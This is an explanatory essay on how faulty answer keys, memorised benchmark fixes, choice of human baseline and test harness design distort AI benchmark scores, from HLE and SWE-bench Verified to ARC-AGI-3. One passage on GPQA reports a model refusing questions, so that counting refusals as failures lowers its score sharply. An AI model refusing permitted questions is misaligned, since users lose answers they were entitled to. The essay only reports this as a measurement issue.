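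The HLE-Verified scores imply that 26% of questions are faulty, so a model that failed all of those could score at most 74%. Claude Fable 5.2 has already reached that level, but it probably hasn't mastered every sound question. Models scored 8 to 20% on the faulty questions before revision, so a good model can still match the key on some of them. The real ceiling is therefore uncertain, and so is how much the exam can still show about stronger models. The exam's makers expect models to reach what they call a "noise ceiling", and plan a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling.

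### SWE-bench Verified: tests that reject working programs

Coding benchmarks can have the same problem, even though they grade with tests instead of an answer key. Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real fix to open-source Python software. The model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests then check whether the bug is gone and everything else still works. If those tests are wrong, they can reject good solutions.

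OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by auditing the original SWE-bench. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 of the 500 problems that OpenAI's o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

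They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a working solution did not need. One problem asked for a program to read Python's type hints, but the tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the description.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. One described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.
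- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests should be most common. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If none of those could be solved and all the others could, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score when OpenAI published the audit was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so the top model would have had less than 3 points left to gain. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems, and some of their tests could have the opposite fault and accept programs that don't work.

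A model can pass some of the faulty tests if it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the problem description did not specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning output included a note that Django, the software being fixed, had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three reproduced details of some problems or their fixes from memory.

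The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, slightly more than the best score rose over those six months. Two models that program equally well could therefore score that far apart because one had seen more of the original fixes.

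## Human baselines: who was tested and what the human figure means

The gap between human and model scores depends as much on the human baseline as on the model's score. "Human performance" can mean the average score of ordinary people, trained annotators or specialists. It can also mean the score of one very good person, the majority vote of a group, or only that at least one person solved each question. The same model can be ahead of people by one of these measures and behind by another.

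Suppose five people take a 100-question test. Each person has an 80% chance of getting each question right, and their mistakes are unrelated. The table shows four human baselines that a researcher could report from their answers.

| Human baseline | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Average of the five people | 80% |
| Best of the five people | About 85% |
| Majority vote on each question | 94% |
| Questions that at least two people solved | 99% |

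A model that scores 90% is 10 points ahead of the average person but 4 points behind the majority vote. The best person scores 5 points above the average only by luck, since all five are equally good. Real people tend to find the same questions hard, so voting usually helps less than in this example, and it lowers the score on questions that most people get wrong.

The human baselines for the first version of ARC-AGI are about as far apart. In this test, people work out the rule behind a few example grids and apply it to a new one. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that two people who tried the first version's private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. In an independent study described in the online post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, crowdworkers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles, but 99% of the puzzles were solved by at least one of the ten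 workers assigned to them. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on a similar set in late 2024, 10 points below the better of the two testers and 24 points above the average crowdworker.

Publishing more than one human figure avoids some of this confusion. Epoch AI marks both the top and the average participant on its charts for Earthborne Rangers, a benchmark with 21 objectives. The original baseline for ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, was the second-best person's performance, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

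### SimpleBench: nine people and 25 questions each

SimpleBench tests common sense with questions about space, time and social situations, and some trick questions. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes 213 six-option questions that the makers intended to be easy for people but hard for the models of the time. At launch in 2024, the human baseline was 83.7%, based on nine people, and the best model score was 41.7%, from OpenAI's o1-preview.

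The nine people were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and each answered 25 randomly chosen questions, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page from the maker of an AI browser. If those roughly 225 answers were independent, the standard error would be √(0.837 × 0.163/225), or 2.5 points, and the 95% margin of error about 5 points either way.

That margin is too small because it leaves out differences between people. Another group of nine could be better or worse at such questions. If people's true scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, which is a guess, the standard error rises to 3.6 points. With only nine people, statisticians also multiply the standard error by 2.31 instead of 1.96, which gives a margin of about 8 points. The average score of people like these could then plausibly be from 75% to 92%.

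The table tracks the best model on SimpleBench. The last column divides the gap between the human and model scores by the gap's standard error. That calculation uses a standard error of 3.6 points for the human baseline and the usual standard error formula for a model's score on 213 questions.

| Date | Best model | Score | Human gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7% | 42.0 points | 8.5 |
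| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 7.3 points | 1.6 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% | 1.8 points | 0.4 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% | −2.9 points | −0.7 |

The June date comes from a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko, and the September scores come from a snapshot Tabbit collected on September 8. The best model was clearly behind people in 2024, but by late 2025 the gap was already small enough to be due to chance. Claude Fable 5.1's lead over people is even less certain than Gemini 3 Pro's shortfall was, so nothing important changed when a model's score passed 83.7%.

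In the latest scores, the best models did about as well on these questions as the nine people. This doesn't show that models beat typical adults, since nine volunteers with a minimum level of mathematics aren't a random sample. It also doesn't show that models beat people who are good at such puzzles. An older page, SimpleBench's *Simple Bench*, says that English speakers, including smart high-school students, "can score 90%+", and no model in the September snapshot reached 90%.

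SimpleBench has also become a poor test for ranking the top models. The top five in the snapshot scored between 81.9% and 86.6%, a spread of 10 questions. On a test this long, the scores of five equally good models would typically spread by roughly 4 points through luck alone, even if they all answered the same questions.

### GPQA: specialists and skilled outsiders

Rein and colleagues tested two groups of people on GPQA, the science test they introduced in 2023. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the results on the full set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the question's field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting errors they identified in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, 9 points above guessing, even though they spent more than half an hour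 per question on average and could search the web.

When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39%, 5 points above the skilled outsiders and 26 points below the specialists. The relevant comparison depends on how the model will be used. A chemist who has a biology question and no biologist to ask would want to know whether the model does better than a chemist with a search engine, while a laboratory that wants to replace a biologist's advice needs to compare the model with the specialists.

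Neither figure applies directly to GPQA Diamond, the 198-question subset on which developers usually report scores. The subset includes only questions that both specialist checkers answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. Because those specialists' answers helped determine which questions were included, their answers can't provide a fair baseline for the subset.

A new specialist would probably score higher on Diamond than on the full set. Suppose specialists have a 95% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 53% chance on the other half, for an average of 74%. Two specialists would both be right on about 90% of the easier half and 28% of the harder half. A test made up of the questions both got right would therefore contain mostly easier ones, and a third specialist would average about 85% on it. If every question were equally hard for specialists, the third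 specialist would still average 74%.

The best models now score above all these figures. The 94.1% that Agarwal and Jain list for GPQA Diamond is 20 points above the specialists' adjusted score on the full set and 9 points above the 85% in the example. Measuring the lead properly would require testing another group of specialists on Diamond itself.

How the test counts refusals can matter even more than which specialists take it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond in tests by the company Vals AI. When Fable 5 refused a question, Vals AI gave it to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Counting refusals as failures cut the score to 55.56%, below even the specialists' unadjusted 65%. The lower score reflects how often the model is willing to answer, which matters to a biologist who wants to use it, but it is not evidence that specialists know more.

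### ARC-AGI-2: 100% of puzzles, 60% of attempts

The listed human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the puzzles, means that at least two people solved each puzzle. No individual is known to have scored 100%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that the organisation's website also gives an average human score of 60%.

Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in 90-minute sessions in a conference room. They came from varied occupations, and neither occupation nor experience with mathematics or programming clearly predicted how well they did. They made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, and 62% of those attempts succeeded. For the final benchmark, the researchers report a success rate of 66% across all attempts, or 75% when they grouped the results by puzzle.

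A puzzle qualified only if at least two people solved all or part of it within their first two tries. If nine people each have a 60% chance of solving a puzzle, it will qualify 99.6% of the time. Even a puzzle that only one person in nine can solve will qualify about a quarter of the time. So a panel can have a perfect score even if the average score is 60% and most people can't solve some of the puzzles.

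People's average score on the puzzles used to score models is less certain. The estimate in the online post is 53% or lower, because about 4.8 people solved each puzzle and the organisers had said that nine or ten people tried each one. But Chollet and colleagues' totals imply an average of only 7.3 attempts per grid. If that average also holds for these puzzles, 4.8 successes would be 66%.

The testing conditions may have lowered the scores too. Participants received $115 to $150 for the session plus $5 for each puzzle they solved, so they could earn more by giving up on a hard puzzle and trying the next one. The median attempt took 2.3 minutes. People with no deadline might solve more.

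The table compares four model scores with both human figures. Negative numbers mean that the model is ahead.

| Model score | Gap to the 100% panel | Gap to the 60% average |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0% (best in May 2025) | 97 points | 57 points |
| 52.9% (GPT-5.2) | 47 points | 7 points |
| 85% (Gemini Deep Think) | 15 points | −25 points |
| 92.5% (best by August 2026) | 7.5 points | −32.5 points |

In May 2025, both baselines supported the conclusion that people were far better at the puzzles. They now lead to different conclusions about who is ahead. The 60% average is the better guide to whether a model outperforms an ordinary person. The 100% shows that people can solve the remaining puzzles, but not that any one person would beat the model.

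### Claims of superhuman scores

SuperGLUE, the language benchmark on which a model beat the human baseline by a tenth of a point in 2020, averaged several kinds of human baseline into one figure. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, traced how researchers had produced each baseline. For most tasks, it was the score of a majority vote among several people. For the task of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it was the average of four people's scores, which ranged from 79% to 82%. A majority vote might well have scored higher, so the method affected how far ahead or behind the models appeared.

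On many of the tasks, people answered only 100 questions, while models answered the whole test. For BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, those 100 were about 3% of the total. People scored 89.0% and a leading model scored 92.4%. The human score alone has a standard error of 3.1 points, so the model's 3.4-point lead was only about 1.1 standard errors.

Pay and preparation also varied. Crowdworkers earned $23.75 an hour on some tasks and $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD, a reading test where the best model beat people by 4.7 points. Declerck and colleagues suggest the low pay may explain part of this lead, though they didn't test whether better-paid workers would do better.

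The first version of the reading test SQuAD used a still harsher human baseline. It took one worker's answer as the human prediction and marked it against the other workers' answers to the same question, so a worker who chose slightly different words could lose the point. The best model led the human score by 8.3 points on exact matches. On SQuAD2.0, which used a majority vote as the human prediction to smooth out such differences, the lead was 4.1 points. The questions also differed, so the change in method may not explain the whole drop.

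Errors in the answer key can also cause careful people to be marked wrong. One BoolQ question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The accompanying passage calls shower gel a "perfectly acceptable substitute" for shampoo, but the official answer is yes. A model may still be marked correct by picking up patterns in the training data that are unrelated to the passage.

Declerck and colleagues conclude that these results did not establish superhuman ability, but that the same faults make it impossible to claim that people were still better. Poor baselines can also favour people. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better* argues that an earlier comparison of language comprehension overestimated people and underestimated models.

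### The same people under different conditions

A human baseline can change by more than 10 points even when the questions and the kind of people tested stay the same. *HumanVQA* tested this with 960 questions about images, taken from ten benchmarks and reduced to two answer options each. In the online study, 100 people saw some images for 80 milliseconds and others for as long as they liked, and read the question either before or after seeing the image.

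People scored 66.9% when they glimpsed the image and read the question afterwards, and 81.0% when they read the question first and then took their time. Of the 20 models tested on the same questions, 13 beat the lower figure and 6 beat the higher one. The researchers recommend the slower condition for comparisons, since models also receive the question with an image that doesn't disappear.

The gap from the published baseline was much larger on V\*, a test of small details in large images. People in the new study scored only 60.6% under the most favourable condition, compared with a published human score of 98.95%. Having only two options should have made guessing easier, but they saw the images at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in, so many details were probably too small to see. The lower score is therefore a poor estimate of human ability, but it shows that human scores on such a test depend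 partly on how the images are displayed.

Few benchmark reports give enough detail to catch such problems. Of the 49 reports in which the researchers found a human baseline, 28 did not state how many people were tested. Only one report mentioned a time limit for people, and only one gave the screen resolution.

Human and model scores also need to follow the same scoring rule. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote groups of four related questions that they expected people to find easy. The top five models answered 96 to 98% of single questions correctly, but averaged 85.8% when they had to get all four questions in a group right. People make mistakes too, and someone who answers 98% of such questions correctly would get all four right in about 92% of the groups if the mistakes were unrelated. Comparing the models with an assumed human score of 100%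 would therefore show a gap of about 14 points instead of 6.

### When a rough baseline is enough

Many benchmark makers never meant their human score to be precise. *HumanVQA* acknowledges that the published figures it checked were meant only to show that people could do the tasks. Testing hundreds of people is expensive, and a rough figure can be good enough when models score far below it.

SimpleBench's launch results support this argument. The choice of nine people could not explain a 42-point gap, even with an 8-point margin of error. The early ARC-AGI-2 scores also support it, because a model at 3% was far behind both the average person and the panel. In both cases, a careful study would have changed the size of the gap but not the conclusion that people did much better.

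The argument fails when people use a rough baseline to decide whether a model has caught up with humans. By late 2025, the gap on SimpleBench had fallen to 7 points, which was too small for a baseline of nine people to show whether a model had caught up. With 900 people and the same assumed differences between them, the margin of error on the human average would be less than 1 point.

But testing more people doesn't fix a baseline of the wrong kind. On ARC-AGI-2, the average human score and the panel score differ by 40 points. On GPQA, the scores of specialists and skilled non-specialists differ by 31. The two human scores on V\* differ by 38, so a model that scored 80% would be 19 points below one and 19 points above the other. So the choice of baseline can matter even when the gap between a model and people is 30 points.

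The remedy is mostly better reporting. Declerck and colleagues recommend training and motivating the people tested, stating who they were and how much they were paid, explaining how their answers were combined, and publishing each person's answers. Other researchers could use those individual answers to calculate an average, a majority vote and a best score from the same study. In 2025, Wei and colleagues proposed a checklist specifically for human baselines, which *Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists among work on evaluation and reporting.

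Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, developers who report a human baseline should state the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. Developers who have no human baseline should explain why and give another point of reference, such as expert judgement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found noticeable differences between this standard and what three developers disclosed in their reports from spring 2025.

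## ARC-AGI-3 from launch to near-perfect scores

When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it credited people with a score of 100%, and no leading model scored above 1%. About eight months later, by mid-November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). The games stayed the same, but the models, the harness and some scoring details had changed.

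### 135 games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, describes a benchmark of 135 turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, the player has to discover that one key turns a container, that another dips it in paint, and that the goal is to copy a pattern in the top left corner. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

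Twenty-five of the games are public. Official scores for commercial models come from another 55, called the semi-private set, which the foundation doesn't publish but has to send to the companies' servers. The last 55 are for a competition in which programs run offline.

The foundation tested 414 candidate games on members of the public, about ten people per game, and considered only games that at least two people fully solved. It also checked that random moves would almost never solve a level, except the easy first one. Neither rule depends on what frontier models get wrong, so adversarial selection is an unlikely cause of the gap.

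At launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first with 0.37% and Claude Opus 4.6 third with 0.25%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The April version of the technical report puts Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. The next models scored lower than that, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

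The benchmark could not reliably rank these two models even at launch. They were more than 99 points behind the human score but only a quarter of a point apart. Clearing the first two levels of one six-level game at human speed would add 0.26 points, so a lucky start in one of the 55 games could have reversed their order.

### How the score counts moves

A model doesn't get full credit just for finishing a level. Its score depends on how many moves it needed compared with people:

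level score = (human moves/model's moves)², up to a maximum of 115%

A model that takes twice as many moves as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The designers squared the ratio of human moves to model moves because the unsquared ratio would give half credit for taking twice as many moves, which they considered too generous. Only moves that affect the game count, so thinking between moves doesn't lower the score.

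Later levels also count for more. In a six-level game, the first level has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 6, out of a total of 21. A model that takes twice as many moves as humans to clear the first level of every such game, and then gets stuck, scores 1.2% overall.

To save money, the foundation stops an official run once a model has used five times the human number of moves on a level. A model that needed ten times as many would score 0% on the level instead of 1%. According to the report, the effect on scores is negligible. The effect could be larger for a model that learns a game slowly but would play the later levels well, because the run would end before the model reached them.

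The cut-off can be used to estimate how much the squaring lowered the scores. A level completed before the cut-off earns at least 4%, so GPT-5.5's total of 0.43% means it completed at most about 11% of the levels, counted by weight. Full credit for those levels would have raised its score by at most about 10 points.

### The 100% human score

The first human baseline was the second-best of about ten players. In April, ARC Prize replaced it with the median player on each level, counting only people who completed that level. One reason was that an unlucky early choice in one game could prevent a player from achieving the lowest number of moves. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would no longer rule out a perfect total.

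The two changes together raised scores by only about half a point, but the choice of baseline matters more for a strong model. If the second-best player finished a level in 20 moves and the median player in 28, a model that takes 28 moves gets 51% under the old rule and 100% under the new one.

Scoring 100% is slightly easier than matching the median player on every level, which is how ARC Prize describes that score, because models earn a bonus for fast levels. In a six-level game, a model that earns 115% on each of the first five levels can take about a quarter more moves than the median player on the last one and still score 100%.

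The human score of 100% means only that at least two people solved each game. The same was true of ARC-AGI-2, where people averaged about 60%. On the 25 public games, players solved the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved another. Many who failed the harder game still came close, since its ten best players all completed at least six of its nine levels.

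In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, OpenAI (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games under the official formula. Some testers could probably have done better with more patience. The suggested limit was 20 minutes per game, but half of the unsuccessful attempts ended within 5.9 minutes. This may be because the pay rewarded moving on from a hard game, as in the ARC-AGI-2 study.

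It is also unclear whether the average would be the same on the semi-private games. The technical report describes the public games as easier, but ARC Prize's testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set.

### The dispute over the harness

OpenAI argued that the low scores came largely from the harness, the software that connected its models to the games. Its models write private reasoning before they act, and ChatGPT normally keeps that reasoning for the rest of a task. The official harness deleted it after every move, so the model could see its past moves and the short notes in its replies, but not the reasoning behind them.

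The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the history passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most about 42 past screens. The sixth level of one game takes about 50 moves, so the model could reach a point where it no longer had the screens from the start of the level.

OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the model's reasoning between moves and summarising old messages (compaction) instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than their official scores, but the comparison is informative because both runs used the same model and games.

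The foundation argued that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need special software for each new task. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, said such a system should be able to solve the games without instructions or tools because ordinary people can. A common interface also lets the foundation compare models from different companies under the same conditions.

Its technical report supports this with an experiment using a harness from Duke University. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game, but on another the model scored 0% with and without it. The foundation concluded that models could read the screens and send moves well enough, and that gains from a specially built harness don't carry over to unseen games. The first conclusion is sound, but the second is too strong. The Duke researchers had built the harness around three other games, so the 97.1%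 score also came on a game they had not designed it for. The game on which Opus 4.6 failed was the one that only 2 of 14 people solved.

The foundation also studied 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 to see how the models failed. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had seen what both important keys did by its sixth move but never combined them into a plan. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for Breakout. In a third, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 moves with a wrong idea of what clicking did, then tried to apply that idea to the second level.

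The last two failures could come from poor reasoning, memory that the harness deleted, or both. The paint game is better evidence of a weakness in the model, because six moves are far too few to push anything out of its history. Even there, some reasoning may have been lost between moves.

Chollet partly accepted OpenAI's criticism. According to The Decoder, he still ruled out software built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies make comparisons less equal, but considered this acceptable if the foundation reports the settings and the cost.

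### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

The foundation therefore tested GPT-6 Astra with both kinds of harness in September 2026. The standard harness lets the model choose notes to carry forward. The provider adapter uses OpenAI's own methods for keeping reasoning and compacting long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference |
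|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

Changing the harness affected scores more than changing the reasoning effort. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the model scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. The 99.9% run with the adapter cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best standard run.

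Scores vary by 45.2 points across reasoning settings with the standard harness and by 3.2 points with the adapter. The adapter scores show almost nothing about whether extra reasoning helps, because they are all close to the maximum. The standard harness shows a large effect, but part of it may come from how well the model handles losing its reasoning between moves.

Oddly, the model scored 17.7 points higher with no reasoning than with low reasoning on the standard harness. The foundation runs each setting only once, and with 55 games a score near 35% can have a standard error of up to 6.4 points, but the difference is still rather large to be chance. One possible explanation is that a model with no private reasoning does its thinking in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

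With the adapter and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median player on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median covers only people who finished the level, so the comparison, if anything, understates the model's advantage. The foundation had expected models to still need more exploration than people even after learning to win, but now says this was wrong for frontier models.

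The 99.9% run used fewer moves but cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid people about $13 per attempt, not counting bonuses.

The foundation decided to keep reporting both scores because the standard harness shows how models compare with the same minimal interface, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. The foundation still thinks that a future general intelligence should succeed with the standard harness. It does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is a general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real-world situations.

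Mixing the two scores makes comparisons misleading. Constantin notes that many reports, including one by The Next Web, which also published her article, compare GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, so it still leads Sol, but by 55 points instead of 92.

### Later models

The table combines these results with the July score from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and the newest models' scores from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

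| Model | When reported | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

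With the adapters, ARC-AGI-3 is saturated. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are only 2.5 points apart, little more than one standard error. With the standard harness, the same two models are 20.5 points apart, and Claude Fable 5.2 is 31.4 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. Whether the games separate these models therefore depends on the harness.

Even on the standard scores, the order of the top models is uncertain. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 10.9 points, which could be as little as 1.3 standard errors with 55 games and one run each. Its lead over Gemini 4 Argon is much more certain, at 3.6 standard errors or more. A company that plans to use OpenAI's memory features would also need to know how Claude Fable 5.2 performs with comparable features before choosing it for this kind of task.

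### How much of the gap was ability

The choice of human baseline accounts for about half of the original gap. GPT-5.5 was 99.6 points below the official human score, but only about 48 points below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, if that estimate also holds for the semi-private games. The squared formula lowers the average tester's score as well as the models' scores.

The remaining 48 points are harder to divide between harness and ability. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent by the same Duke team with a score of 50.2% on the public games, dated 13 March 2026. The agent uses code to search a record of the game. If the score is right, a system built on a model from before the launch could already match the average tester on those games.

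That result is self-reported, the team had used three of the 25 games to develop its methods, and the human testers couldn't write code. Public scores can also reflect what a harness's designers know about the games. The foundation showed this by building as much human knowledge as it could into its own harness, which scored 95.3%.

By July, several general-purpose harnesses had reached about 99% on the public games. One of them, Schema, has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues report 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, without changing the models. They reran games that scored below 80 with the stronger model and kept the better result. This raises the total somewhat, but it can't explain most of the gap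 between 99% and the single-digit scores that models of the same generation got with the official harness.

The launch scores were therefore poor evidence that models couldn't work out unfamiliar games, though much better evidence that they couldn't do so with so little memory of their own reasoning. People played with their memories intact, so the adapter gives a fairer comparison of how well models and people learn a new game.

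But models also improved a great deal. The best score with the standard harness rose from below 1% to 81.2%, which a better harness can't explain. The gap can't be split into fixed shares for models and harnesses, because their effects interact. For GPT-6 Astra alone, the adapter added 36 to 81 points, depending on the reasoning effort.

Some of the improvement may come from practice at this kind of game rather than a general ability to learn. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. Opus 5 was well ahead of Claude Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-3, but the two were statistically tied on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. The foundation had already seen signs of a model being familiar with its earlier puzzles. Gemini 3 correctly used the puzzles' standard colour code in its reasoning,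 although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC-AGI.

Leaked games are a less likely explanation. The winner of the 2026 competition, which keeps its final test games off company servers, scored 72.56%, according to Faisal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an open-weight model. It ran for nine hours on one graphics card without internet access. Its agents tested ideas about each game's rules in short bursts of moves. They saved confirmed rules, rejected rules and useful programs in files, which they could consult after earlier moves had dropped out of the model's memory.
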